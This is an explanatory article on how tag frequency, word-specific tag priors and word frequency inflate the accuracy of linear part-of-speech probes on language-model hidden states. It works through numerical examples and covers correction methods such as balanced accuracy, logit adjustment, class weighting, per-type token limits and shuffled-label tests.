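# Frequency confounds in linear probes for parts of speech

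## Part-of-speech probes and three ways frequency can enter them

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal vectors to find out what information those vectors carry. Researchers often use probes to test for parts of speech, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports that a linear probe trained on ELMo, a 2018 language model, labelled 97.2% of words correctly. A score this high can have causes unrelated to grammar, although many readers take it as evidence that the model has learned what nouns and verbs are. A few words and a few parts of speech make up much of any text, and a classifier can get answers right from that unevenness alone.

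### Tags, tokens and treebanks

A part-of-speech tag is a label such as NOUN or VERB for a word in a text. *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines the categories by grammatical behaviour and only loosely by meaning. For example, English nouns can follow "a" or "the" and often have a plural, and verbs take endings such as "-s" and "-ing". Tagsets differ in how finely they divide the vocabulary. The version of the Penn Treebank tagset that Hewitt and Liang used has 45 tags, including separate tags for "eat", "ate" and "eaten". Universal Dependencies, a project that publishes annotated text in many languages, uses 17 and tags all three forms as VERB.

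A treebank is a collection of sentences in which annotators have marked each word's tag and each sentence's grammatical structure. The English Web Treebank, completed in 2012, holds 254,830 words in 16,624 sentences from blogs, newsgroups, emails, product reviews and question-and-answer sites, according to the textbook chapter *Overview of English Syntax*.

A token is one occurrence of a word in a text. A word type is a distinct word form, which counts once however often it occurs. Take two sentences:

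- Her love of music grew.
- They love the garden.

Excluding full stops, the example sentences contain nine tokens but eight word types, because "love" occurs twice. It is a noun after "her" and a verb after "they", so the word type does not determine the tag, and each token needs its own. Some words can take more than two tags; for example, Jurafsky and Martin list six Penn tags for "back", including adjective in "a back seat", noun in "the back" and verb in "senators back the bill".

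### From a sentence to a score

A language model first splits its input into subwords, which are often whole words. Some words are split further. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) gives the example of "linguistics", which GPT-3 splits into "ling", "u" and "istics". Engineers usually call these pieces tokens too, but here a token is always a word. Each subword starts with a vector, a list of numbers that depends only on the subword. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a new vector for each position, mixing in information from other positions. These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states.

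The representation of a token is its vector at a given layer. If a word consists of several subwords, the researcher must pick one of their vectors or average them. Older word-embedding models such as Word2Vec have only static representations, with one fixed vector for each word type, so "love" has the same vector in both sentences. The later layers of a modern model give contextual representations, which vary with the sentence. In a left-to-right model, only the words before "love" can provide context for its vector, but here "her" and "they" are enough to tell the two uses apart.

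To train a probe, the researcher runs the model over the sentences of a treebank and stores the vector of each token with its tag. The model itself stays frozen, meaning that nothing in the probe's training changes its weights. The probe then computes

softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the vector of a token, A is a table of weights with one row for each tag, and b is a list of intercepts, one number for each tag. For each tag t, the probe multiplies the numbers in h by the weights in that tag's row, adds up the products and adds the intercept. Call the result s(t). Softmax turns these scores into probabilities: p(t | h) is exp(s(t)) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all tags. Training adjusts A and b to make the average of −log p(correct tag | h) as small as possible over the training tokens.

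Suppose the two sentences with "love" were not in the training set. We can use invented numbers to show how a trained probe would tag them. In this example, there are only two tags, each vector has two numbers, and training has produced weights (2, 0) and intercept 0.5 for NOUN, and weights (0, 2) and intercept 0 for VERB.

- In "Her love of music grew", let the vector of "love" be (0.9, 0.2). NOUN scores 2.3 and VERB 0.4, so the probe gives NOUN a probability of 87%.
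- In "They love the garden", let it be (0.3, 0.8). NOUN scores 1.1 and VERB 1.6, so VERB wins with 62%.

Both predictions are correct. With a static vector, the probe would have made the same prediction both times, so one would have been wrong.

Held-out data are sentences that the researcher keeps out of training. The probe's accuracy is the share of held-out tokens for which its highest-scoring tag matches the treebank's. Hewitt and Liang, for instance, trained on 39,832 sentences of the Penn Treebank and measured accuracy on a separate part of it.

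Researchers still use this recipe, now on newer models. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the same formula and describes linear probes as widely used. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies the two-label version to whole sentences, using hidden states from open OLMo, Llama and Gemma models.

### The inference in dispute

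The step from a probe's score to a claim about the model has the form of a short argument:

1. The probe labels the tags of held-out tokens accurately.
2. It could not do so unless the representation encoded part of speech.
3. So the model has learned part of speech.

Frequency casts doubt on the claim that a probe can be accurate only if the representation encodes part of speech, though the accuracy itself is undisputed. Hewitt and Liang ask whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task, which is possible because the probe trains on thousands of correct tags. They point out that if a representation preserves everything about its input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it, including tasks unrelated to what the model itself does.

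Researchers often choose linear probes to guard against this. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports the argument that a linear classifier should reveal features the model uses, while a more complex one may work out features the model doesn't use. The restriction helps, but a linear probe can still memorize labels for individual words. Suppose each word type had a single fixed vector of 1,000 numbers. If no vector were a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), a linear probe could store any set of labels for 1,001 word types, even random labels. That many word types can cover a large part of ordinary English text if they are the most common ones.

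If "learned" implies use, the conclusion also needs more than the two premises, because a representation can encode part of speech without the model using it. Millière distinguishes the worry that the information is present but unused from the worry that it is absent and the probe reconstructs the tag from memorised words or other cues. Frequency bears mainly on the second worry.

### Three kinds of frequency

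"Frequency" can mean how common a tag is, how often a particular word carries a particular tag, or how common the word is. A probe can use each of these in a different way to predict tags correctly.

**The class prior** is p(t), the share of tokens that carry tag t. Nouns are the largest class in the English Web Treebank. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* give 43,075 noun tokens, 17% of the total, where an even split over 17 tags would give each about 6%. The class prior enters the probe through the intercepts. If the vectors contained no information about tags, the best probe would ignore them and set each intercept to log p(t) plus a shared constant. It would then call every token a noun and be right 17% of the time. When the vectors carry some information but leave a tag in doubt, the intercepts favour the more common tag. In the invented example, the extra 0.5 for NOUN lowers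 the probability of the verb tag for "love", which would otherwise have been 73%.

**The word-specific tag prior** is p(t | w), the share of occurrences of word type w that carry tag t. In the same treebank, Universal Dependencies counts "the" as a determiner 9,860 times, a pronoun 9 times, an adposition (the class of prepositions) twice and a particle once. So p(DET | the) is 9,860 / 9,872, or 99.9%. A probe that can recognise "the" from its vector can therefore label it correctly almost every time without further information. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) calls it memorisation when a probe extracts the identity of a word and attaches the label it has stored for that word. Testing on held-out sentences offers little protection against this, because they share most of their common words with the training sentences. Contextual vectors don't rule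 it out either, since the identity of the word remains strongly present in them.

Recognition helps much less with a word such as "work". Universal Dependencies counts it as a noun 121 times and as a verb 107 times in GUM, another English treebank. These counts are for the dictionary entry, which includes forms such as "worked". Someone who knew only the entry and always answered "noun" would be right 53% of the time.

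**Word frequency** here means how often a word type occurs in the model's training text. Jurafsky and Martin note that function words such as "of", "it" and "and" tend to be frequent, and that "the" is the most common word in written English. In the English Web Treebank, the 20,096 determiner tokens belong to only 43 word types, an average of 467 occurrences each, though "the" and "a" account for most of these tokens. The noun tokens belong to 7,811 types, an average of between five and six occurrences each. If some weighted sum of the numbers in a vector rises with the word's frequency in the training text, a probe could use that sum to separate many determiners from many nouns, even if it recognised no individual words and the vectors contained no grammatical information. Experiments are needed to find out whether real vectors carry such a signal.

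In ordinary text, these advantages occur together. "The" is extremely common and nearly always a determiner, so a probe could label it correctly because of either fact. But the advantages are independent, as three invented data sets show. Each data set contains only nouns and verbs, and each cell gives what a probe could gain from one kind of frequency alone.

| Data set | Class prior | Word-specific tag prior | Word frequency in the model's training text |
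|---|---|---|---|
| Ten nouns and ten verbs, all equally common; each occurs 50 times, always with the same tag | 50%, a coin toss | 100% | 50% |
| Ten words like "love", all equally common; each occurs 40 times as a noun and 10 times as a verb | 80%, by always answering NOUN | 80%, the same answer | 80%, the same answer |
| 500 tokens of very common verbs and 500 of rare nouns; every held-out word is new to the probe | 50% | 50%, since the probe has no stored label for any of the words | 100% |

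The data set with ten nouns and ten verbs matters most in practice. Its tag counts are equal, so there is no imbalance between tags to correct. But a probe that memorises the label of each of the twenty words would get every held-out token right, even if the vectors of the ten nouns had nothing in common.

### What "linguistic structure" can mean

How much this weakens the inference depends on what a representation must contain to count as encoding part of speech. Belinkov complains that the literature uses words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them precisely, and "linguistic structure" has the same problem. People use the term for at least three claims, which need different evidence.

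The most modest claim is that the representation contains **a category shared by many words**. The vectors of "cat", "mango" and "beauty" would have some property in common that the vectors of "draw" and "provide" lack. A probe that learned this property from some nouns could then label nouns that were not in its training data. Static vectors can have this structure, but a list of memorised words does not, because its grouping exists only in the probe's stored labels.

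A stronger claim is that the representation contains **a category assigned by context**, so that "love" is grouped with the nouns in "Her love of music grew" and with the verbs in "They love the garden". This is closer to what grammarians mean by a part of speech, since they define parts of speech largely by how words combine with their neighbours. Static vectors cannot represent a category that changes with context. A high score over a whole treebank doesn't show that a representation contains one if most of the tokens are words like "the", whose tag hardly ever changes.

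The most demanding claim is that part of speech is **a category the model uses** in making its own predictions. (The claims are ordered by difficulty, but a harder claim doesn't always imply the easier ones: a model could use a category that it attached to word types regardless of context.) Belinkov points out that the probe and the model train separately, so the probe's accuracy establishes a correlation between vectors and tags but doesn't show what the model does with them. A tag is decodable if a probe can predict it from the vector, whether or not the model uses it. To show use, an experimenter has to intervene. For example, they could remove from the vector of "love" in "They love" whatever marks it as a verb, then check whether the model still gives a high probability to an object such as "the garden".

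## How uneven tag counts raise a probe's accuracy

The class prior is the easiest of the three kinds of frequency to trace through a linear probe, because it adds the same amount to a given tag's score for every token. How much it raises accuracy depends on the number of tags and how unequal their counts are.

### The prior in the intercept

For nouns and verbs, Bayes' rule gives

log [p(NOUN | h) / p(VERB | h)] = log [p(h | NOUN) / p(h | VERB)] + log [p(NOUN) / p(VERB)]

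The left-hand side is the log-odds of noun against verb for a token with vector h. It is zero when the two tags are equally likely and positive when noun is likelier. On the right, the first term compares how often nouns and verbs have a vector like h, and the second compares how common the two tags are. (Logarithms here are natural, except where the unit is bits.)

A linear probe computes the log-odds as the difference between two scores, s(NOUN) − s(VERB). The weights supply the part of this difference that varies with h, and the intercepts supply a constant. The match with Bayes' rule is exact when the vectors of each tag form a Gaussian cluster (a bell curve in many dimensions) and all the clusters have the same covariance, meaning the same spread and shape. Let μ(t) be the mean vector of tag t and Σ the shared covariance matrix. The terms that contain the square of h are then equal for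 all tags and cancel, and the best possible probe has

- weights for tag t: Σ⁻¹μ(t)
- intercept for tag t: −½ μ(t)ᵀΣ⁻¹μ(t) + log p(t)

The class prior appears only in the intercept. If a researcher duplicated every noun token in the data, the noun intercept would rise by log 2, or 0.69, relative to the others, and the weights would stay the same.

Real hidden states need not form Gaussian clusters, but much of this result holds even when they don't. *Equity-Directed Bootstrapping* (2021) deals with logistic regression, the two-tag version of the probe. If a data set samples the two classes at different rates, only the intercept needs adjusting, by the logarithm of the ratio between the rates. This is exact if the true log-odds are a linear function of h. Otherwise the probe can only find the best straight boundary, and extra nouns can tilt that boundary as well as shift it, because they make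 errors on nouns count for more in training.

*Transfer Learning for Linear Discriminant Analysis with a Shared Classification Signal* (2026) uses a simulation to isolate the intercept's effect on linear discriminant analysis, a classifier based on the equal-covariance Gaussian model. The simulation compared three intercepts while keeping the direction that separates the classes fixed. Each data set had 100 features and 200 examples, with 30 to 170 examples in the positive class. With an uncorrected intercept, test error rose clearly when the class sizes were very unequal. A correction derived from theory removed much of this increase and performed nearly as well as the best intercept, which the experimenters found using the test set. With about 100 examples of each class, the three intercepts performed similarly.

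A probe learns the class prior from its training data. The slope of the training loss with respect to tag t's intercept is the average probability the probe gives t minus t's share of the training tokens. Training without a penalty on the intercepts stops when this slope is zero, so the two quantities are then equal. The intercepts therefore settle at log p(t) plus a constant when the vectors contain no information about the tags. Softmax cancels the constant, so the logarithm of a tag's count works as well as the logarithm of its share, as *Neural Prior Estimation* (2026) notes.

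### Nouns and verbs at 80 to 20

Suppose that only one feature of a representation, x, is related to the tag. Among nouns, x follows a bell curve with mean 0.5, and among verbs one with mean −0.5. Both curves have a variance of 1, so they overlap heavily. The noun weight is 0.5 and the verb weight −0.5, and the terms with μ² cancel, which leaves log-odds of

x + log [p(NOUN) / p(VERB)]

With equal counts, the second term is zero, so the probe predicts NOUN whenever x is above 0. That threshold is half a standard deviation below the noun mean, so 69.1% of nouns are above it. By symmetry, 69.1% of verbs are below it, and the probe's accuracy is 69.1%.

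Now let 80% of the tokens be nouns. The second term becomes log 4, or 1.386, and the probe answers NOUN whenever x is above −1.386. The new threshold is 1.886 standard deviations below the noun mean and 0.886 below the verb mean. Recall, the share of a tag's tokens that the probe labels correctly, becomes 97.0% for nouns and 18.8% for verbs. Accuracy is

0.8 × 97.0% + 0.2 × 18.8% = 81.4%

The probe's accuracy of 81.4% is 12 points higher than before, but the majority baseline is now 80%. Among 1,000 tokens, the probe labels 776 of the 800 nouns and 38 of the 200 verbs correctly. Always answering NOUN would get 800 right. Using x therefore gains 38 verbs and loses 24 nouns, a net improvement of 14 tokens.

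The representation is the same in both data sets. The two bell curves are in the same positions, and the log-odds rise by 1 for each unit of x. Raising x from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of a noun by 2.72 in both cases, from 1 to 2.72 with equal counts and from 4 to 10.87 with an 80 to 20 split. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) gives the general result that this odds ratio stays the same when the sampling favours one class.

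The probe predicts VERB for only 6% of tokens, although 20% are verbs. The probability it assigns to VERB still averages 20%, but rarely exceeds 50% for any one token. *Replica analysis of overfitting in generalized linear models* (2020) describes this as a known effect in logistic regression, where the classifier rarely predicts the smaller class when class sizes differ greatly.

The prior adds less when the vectors separate the tags better. Here is the same calculation with the noun and verb means at other distances, in standard deviations:

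| Distance between the means | Accuracy, equal counts | Accuracy, 80% nouns | Verb recall, 80% nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 81.4% | 18.8% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 88.8% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 95.0% | 85.0% |

At a distance of 3, the uneven tag counts add less than two points to the probe's accuracy. But a probe can score about 80% on the uneven data even if the representation contains no information about the tag.

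Ordinary English has a milder imbalance between these two tags. Universal Dependencies counts 43,075 noun tokens and 27,888 verb tokens in the English Web Treebank, a split of about 61 to 39. With that split and a distance of 1, accuracy would be 70.8%, less than two points above the figure for equal counts. An 80-to-20 split can still arise when a researcher selects particular words, and yes/no questions about a single tag easily produce one. For example, 83% of the tokens in the treebank are not nouns.

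### Probes without an intercept

Since the prior enters through the intercepts, a researcher might hope to exclude it by training a probe without them, so that the scores are just Ah. This fails if the hidden states share a large mean vector. Write each vector as h = m + g, where m is the mean over all tokens and g is the token's deviation from it. If a(t) is the row of weights for tag t, the tag's score is

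a(t)·m + a(t)·g

The product a(t)·m is the same for every token, so it acts as an intercept. *Zero-Complement Extrapolation* (2026) uses the same algebra in reverse to show that adding a fixed vector to every input of a logistic regression lowers the true intercept by the product of that vector and the weights.

The substitute can work almost as well as an intercept if the 80-to-20 example has a second feature, unrelated to the tag, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 1. A weight of 0.1386 on this feature adds 1.386 to the log-odds on average, and between 1.11 and 1.66 for 95% of tokens. A probe with that weight and no intercept reaches 81.3% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for the probe with an intercept. If the feature's mean were 1, the weight would have to be ten times as large, and random variation in the feature would obscure much of the information in x.

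Averaging a model's hidden states shows whether they have a large shared mean, and subtracting that mean before training prevents the probe's weights from using it to encode the prior. The weights can also encode an estimate of the prior that varies from token to token. *Neural Prior Estimation* computes such an estimate from the representation and subtracts it from the class scores. When the estimate is a linear function of the representation, the correction merges into the classifier's existing weights and intercepts. A probe's intercepts alone therefore don't show how much it relies on the prior.

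### Yes/no probes for rare tags

The prior affects accuracy most when a probe answers a yes/no question about a rare tag. For example, Universal Dependencies lists 931 interjections, such as "yes" and "oh", in the English Web Treebank, or about 0.4% of tokens. A probe that always answers "no" when asked whether a token is an interjection would be about 99.6% accurate, having learned only that interjections are rare.

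Averaging accuracy over many yes/no probes doesn't remove the inflation caused by uneven counts. Suppose a researcher trains one probe for each of the 17 tags. Always answering "no" for tag t gives an accuracy of 1 − p(t), where p(t) is the share of words with that tag. These shares add up to 1, so always answering "no" gives an average accuracy of 16/17, or 94.1%, however common or rare the individual tags are.

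Even if a representation contains real information about interjections, the best probe may almost always predict "not an interjection". When interjections make up 0.5% of the words, the prior log-odds are −5.29. If the means for interjections and other words were one standard deviation apart, as in the example with nouns and verbs, the probe would identify about one interjection in a million. The means must be 3.25 standard deviations apart for it to identify half of them. With equal counts, a probe would be 94.8% accurate at that separation.

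Among 100,000 tokens, 500 of them interjections, the probe at a distance of 3.25 finds 250 of the interjections and wrongly labels 57 other tokens as interjections. Its accuracy is 99.7%, only slightly higher than the 99.5% of a probe that finds none.

### The limit for a full tagset

Uneven tag counts raise accuracy much less when a probe must choose among all the tags, because no tag is common enough to be a good guess. The table shows each tag's share in the English Web Treebank and in a treebank of learner English, based on counts by Universal Dependencies.

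| Tag | English Web Treebank | Learner English |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 17% | 16% |
| Punctuation | 12% | 10% |
| Verb | 11% | 13% |
| Pronoun | 9% | 11% |
| Determiner | 8% | 10% |
| Adjective | 7% | 6% |
| Proper noun | 6% | 2% |
| Auxiliary | 6% | 8% |
| Adverb | 5% | 6% |
| Particle | 3% | 4% |
| Numeral | 2% | 0.9% |
| Interjection | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| X (other) | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Adpositions, conjunctions (two tags) and symbols, together | 14% | 15% |

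The majority baseline, which always answers NOUN, therefore has an accuracy of 17% in the first treebank and 16% in the second. In PUD, a smaller English treebank, the share of nouns is 19%, according to Universal Dependencies.

The prior still affects the choice between any two tags. The English Web Treebank has 46 nouns for every interjection, so a token whose vector fits the interjections 40 times better than the nouns is still more likely to be a noun. The prior can therefore keep a probe from ever predicting a rare tag, with little effect on overall accuracy. A probe that mislabelled every interjection and every token tagged X would lose only about 0.6 points of accuracy.

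The entropy of the tags shows how much the class prior helps across the whole tagset. It is the average of −log₂ p(t) over all tokens, in bits, and is the lowest average loss a probe can reach without any information from the vectors. For 16 equally common tags, it is 4 bits. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, calculated 3.61 bits for the 16 tags in their English data from Universal Dependencies. Knowing how common each tag is therefore lowers this loss by about 0.4 bits per token, and leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about 12 equally common tags. In the learner treebank, the entropy of the 17 tags is 3.54 bits, against 4.09 if they were equally common.

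Among the eleven languages that Pimentel and colleagues studied, uneven tag counts reduce entropy least in English and most in Telugu. Telugu's 14 tags have an entropy of 2.73 bits, 1.1 bits less than the 3.81 they would have if they were equally common, although the Telugu treebank is small.

These savings are small compared with what the vectors contribute. When Pimentel and colleagues trained probes on the multilingual version of BERT, a language model from 2018, the remaining loss for English was 0.23 bits. Of the 3.77-bit reduction from 4 bits, the class prior accounts for 0.39 bits, about a tenth, and the vectors account for the other 3.38. The probes were multi-layer networks, which can extract more than a linear probe. The 3.38 bits also include whatever a probe gains from recognising the word, so they do not measure grammar alone.

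A similar limit follows from accuracy itself, whatever the type of probe. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that a classifier with error rate e over K tags leaves at most

h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

bits of uncertainty about the tag, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). For a probe that is right on 97% of tokens over 16 tags, this comes to 0.31 bits. With a tag entropy of 3.61 bits, the vectors must have supplied at least 3.3, so the class prior cannot explain a score this high over a full tagset.

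With two tags, the same calculation gives a very low minimum for the information the vectors provide about the tag. In the 80-to-20 example, the tag entropy is 0.72 bits, and an accuracy of 81.4% can leave up to 0.69 bits of uncertainty, so the vectors may provide as little as 0.03 bits. For the interjection probe, the tag entropy is 0.045 bits, and an accuracy of 99.5% can leave all of it unresolved, so the class prior alone can account for the score.

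## Correcting a probe's score for class priors

Researchers can correct for uneven tag counts by changing the score, the probe or the data. The noun-verb example provides a simple check on each method, because a score that measured only the representation would be the same with 80% nouns as with equal counts of nouns and verbs. Most of the scores in common use differ between the two cases.

### Scores that allow for tag counts

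The simplest correction is to subtract the majority baseline from the accuracy, which leaves the gain over always predicting the most common tag. In the example, this margin is 1.4 points with 80% nouns and 19.1 points with equal counts. The margin still depends on the prior, because a very common tag leaves little room above the baseline. A margin of one or two points when tag counts are uneven doesn't show that the representation is poor.

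Balanced accuracy gives every tag the same importance. For K tags, it is

(1/K) × the sum of recall(t) over all tags

Balanced accuracy doesn't reward a probe for guessing the common tag. A probe that always answers NOUN scores 50% with two tags and 5.9% with 17. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) explain in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* that the best classifier by this measure chooses the class under which the input is most likely. For a probe, this is the tag with the highest p(h | t), whatever the class prior. Ordinary training doesn't produce this classifier when the counts are uneven, because the prior shifts the probe's threshold, and scoring with balanced accuracy doesn't correct that shift. In the example with 80% nouns, the recalls of 97.0% and 18.8% give a balanced accuracy of 57.9%, compared with 69.1% for equal counts.

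Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the accuracy, and c is the accuracy of random answers that use each tag as often as the probe does. The probe answers NOUN for 93.9% of tokens, so c is 0.8 × 0.939 + 0.2 × 0.061, or 0.763, and kappa is 0.21. With equal tag counts, kappa is 0.38. A probe that always gives the same answer has a kappa of zero under any prior, but other values are hard to compare between data sets with different tag counts.

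Macro F1 is the average over tags of F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the probe's predictions of a tag that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.89 for nouns and 0.29 for verbs, so macro F1 is 0.59. With equal numbers of nouns and verbs, macro F1 is 0.69. Even at a fixed threshold, precision depends on the tag counts. With the threshold at 0, 69.1% of verb predictions are correct when the counts are equal but only 35.9% when 80% of the tokens are nouns, because there are more nouns to mistake for verbs.

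The baseline for macro F1 also varies with class balance. Always answering NOUN scores 0.33 with equal counts and 0.44 with 80% nouns. *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses prompted models to predict grammatical features of languages, reports a majority baseline of 0.653 beside its best macro F1 of 0.909. Without the baseline, a reader could mistake 0.653 for a fairly good result.

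Of these scores, only the area under the ROC curve is the same for both versions of the example. It is the probability that a randomly chosen noun gets a higher noun score than a randomly chosen verb, with ties counting as half. The difference between a random noun's x and a random verb's x has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the probability that it is positive, and therefore the area, is 0.76. Neither adding a constant to every token's noun score nor adding more nouns of the same kind changes how nouns rank against verbs.

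The score doesn't depend on the threshold, however, so it doesn't show how many tokens the probe labels correctly. The probe that finds about one interjection in a million, for instance, also has an area of 0.76. Class priors can also affect the score again when there are more than two tags, because comparing each tag with all others combined produces a comparison group made up mostly of the common tags. Averaging over pairs of tags avoids this, but with 17 tags there are 136 pairs to score.

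Cross-entropy, the average loss per token, uses the probe's probabilities instead of its predicted tags. Subtracting the held-out loss from the tag entropy gives the number of bits per token that the probe gains from the vectors. With 80% nouns, the tag entropy is 0.72 bits and the loss is 0.62 bits, for a gain of 0.11 bits (calculated from unrounded values). With equal counts, the gain is 0.16 bits. When one tag is common, the probe has less uncertainty to remove. Dividing the gain by the tag entropy largely corrects for this, giving 15% with 80% nouns and 16% with equal counts.

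A probe's compression of the labels must be compared with the tag entropy, because a uniform guess is too weak a baseline. *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that applies linear probes to 208 data sets, reports compression relative to a code that treats all labels as equally likely. By this measure, a probe can achieve some compression from the tag shares alone. On a large data set, with no information from the vectors, the ratio approaches 1.4 for an 80-to-20 split and 22 for a yes/no question about a tag with a share of 0.5%. The average ratio in *Holmes* is 1.9, and how impressive that is depends on the label counts of each data set.

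### Correcting the probe

A researcher can undo the effect of the prior on the threshold by subtracting the logarithm of each tag's share from its score before choosing the highest:

s(t) − log p(t)

If the probe's probabilities are right, Bayes' rule turns the result into log p(h | t) plus a constant shared by all tags. For two tags, King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give a more general version. To move from a share y in the training sample to a target share τ, subtract

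log [((1 − τ)/τ) × (y/(1 − y))]

from the intercept. King and Zeng wanted to study rare events such as wars. Of the 303,814 observations in their data, each a pair of countries in one year, only 1,042 were at war. They recommend collecting all the wars and a small sample of the peaceful cases, then using the formula to restore the true rate.

A probe for nouns and verbs needs the opposite adjustment, from a noun share of 0.8 to one of 0.5. The formula gives log 4, or 1.386, and the threshold returns from −1.386 to 0. Among 1,000 tokens, the adjusted probe correctly labels 138 verbs instead of 38 and 553 nouns instead of 776. Balanced accuracy rises to 69.1%, the value for equal counts, while ordinary accuracy falls to the same figure, well below the majority baseline of 80%. The table shows how the adjustment affects the other scores.

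| Score | Equal counts | 80% nouns | 80% nouns, log prior subtracted | 80% nouns, no information in the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.1% | 81.4% | 69.1% | 80.0% |
| Margin over majority baseline | 19.1 points | 1.4 points | −10.9 points | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 69.1% | 57.9% | 69.1% | 50.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| ROC area | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
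| Gain over tag entropy | 0.16 bits | 0.11 bits | −0.12 bits | 0 |

Kappa and macro F1 are still lower than they would be with equal numbers of nouns and verbs, because the test data contain four nouns for every verb. The adjusted probe's probabilities are based on equal numbers, so its cross-entropy is worse than if it had ignored the vectors and used the tag proportions as its probabilities. Cross-entropy should therefore be calculated from the unadjusted probe.

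The subtraction acts on the final scores, so it works whether the probe stores the prior in its intercepts or in weights on a shared mean vector. However, it needs accurate probabilities. Menon and colleagues note that neural networks often give badly calibrated ones, and they multiply log p(t) by a factor that the researcher can tune on held-out data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class counts may differ from the prior a model has effectively learned, and estimates that prior from the model's predictions. For a linear probe, the class counts and the learned prior should agree on the training data unless training stops early or a penalty shrinks the intercepts.

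Menon and colleagues also describe a version that adds log p(t) to the scores during training and leaves it out when predicting. They expect both versions to reach the same solution when the training loss is convex, as it is for a linear probe. Rescaling each tag's weights is a less reliable alternative. In their image-classification tests, where the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest, the size of a class's weights followed its frequency under one common training algorithm but not under Adam, which many researchers use to train probes. If a rare tag has a negative score while another tag's is positive, no positive rescaling can give the rare tag the highest score.

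### Class weights and equal samples

Class weighting multiplies each token's training loss by 1/(K p(t)), so errors on rare tags add more to the loss. In the example, the weight is 0.625 for a noun and 2.5 for a verb. With enough data, the weighted probe puts its threshold at 0 and reaches a balanced accuracy of 69.1%, as if the counts had been equal.

Weighting and subtraction can give different results on real hidden states. According to King and Zeng, weighting can do better when the sample is large and the true log-odds are not a linear function of the inputs. When they are linear, subtraction makes slightly better use of the data. Menon and colleagues add that weighting has little effect if the classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, because a solution with no training loss stays optimal whatever the class weights. This can easily happen with probes, since a hidden state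 may have thousands of numbers and a small data set only a few thousand tokens. Penalizing large coefficients in the probe helps because it keeps the training loss from reaching zero.

Weighting also magnifies annotation errors on rare tags. In the English Web Treebank, one interjection would count as much as 46 nouns, so a few mislabelled interjections could noticeably shift the probe.

A researcher with 800 nouns and 200 verbs could resample to equal counts by keeping all the verbs and a random 200 nouns. This has the same effect on the threshold as weighting but discards 600 nouns. King and Zeng report that equal shares are close to optimal in many situations if examples of both classes are equally easy to collect. When one class is scarce, they suggest keeping more of the other, though seldom more than two to five times as many. The researcher could therefore keep 600 nouns and subtract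 log 3 from the noun intercept.

A probe trained on balanced classes can still be scored on an unbalanced test set. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026), which tests for parts of molecules, trains each probe on classes of equal size, leaves the test set uneven and reports macro F1. In the noun-verb example, this design gives a macro F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.69 on an equal test set, and the difference comes entirely from the test counts.

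The tokens must also be a random selection within each tag. King and Zeng warn against selecting the two classes differently on other variables. In their example, a study takes cancer patients from a hospital and healthy people from the general population, so the groups also differ in their access to health care. The same problem would arise if a probe study took its nouns from emails and its verbs from product reviews, because the probe could then learn to recognise the type of text.

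### Why equal tag counts are not enough

Another problem with random sampling within each tag is that it preserves the uneven word frequencies of ordinary text. In a sample of 1,000 determiners and 1,000 nouns from the English Web Treebank, about 490 of the determiners would be "the". A probe that labelled "the" as a determiner and every other word as a noun would be right on 49% of the determiners and all the nouns. Its balanced accuracy would be 74.5%, and "the" alone would account for everything above 50%.

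None of the scores above corrects for this, because they all count tokens. The training and held-out data also need a limit on the number of tokens from each word type. If a limit of 20 left 400 determiners, "the" would supply 5% of them, and the same probe would have a balanced accuracy of 52.5%.

The limit leaves few tokens for tags with few word types. The treebank has 43 determiner types, so a limit of 20 tokens per type leaves at most 860 determiner tokens, and fewer in practice because some of these types are rare. Nouns lose much less because their tokens are spread over thousands of types. An alternative that keeps all the held-out tokens is to calculate the share of correct answers for each word type, then average these shares within each tag.

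Either method gives "the" no more influence than other common determiners, but a probe can still memorise all 43. The result also describes an artificial mixture of words, so it doesn't predict how well the probe would label ordinary text. It makes sense to report both.

### Shuffling the labels

A shuffled-label test shows how much of a probe's score the class prior can produce alone. The researcher randomly shuffles the tags across all tokens, then trains and tests the probe as before. Each tag keeps its share of the tokens but is no longer related to the vectors. A well-regularised probe, one whose penalty keeps it from fitting random patterns, can then do little except predict the most common tag.

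In the noun-verb example, accuracy falls from 81.4% to about 80%, so the class prior could explain nearly all of the probe's accuracy. A probe that labelled 97% of tokens correctly in the English Web Treebank would fall to about 17%, which rules out the class prior as the main explanation but leaves other explanations open.

Shuffling the labels does not test for memorisation. After shuffling, each occurrence of "the" has its own random tag, so the probe has no stable label to store. A probe that relies entirely on stored labels for words will therefore fail the shuffled task, but may still do very well on the real one. Measuring memorisation requires a random label that stays the same for every occurrence of a word type, as in a control task.

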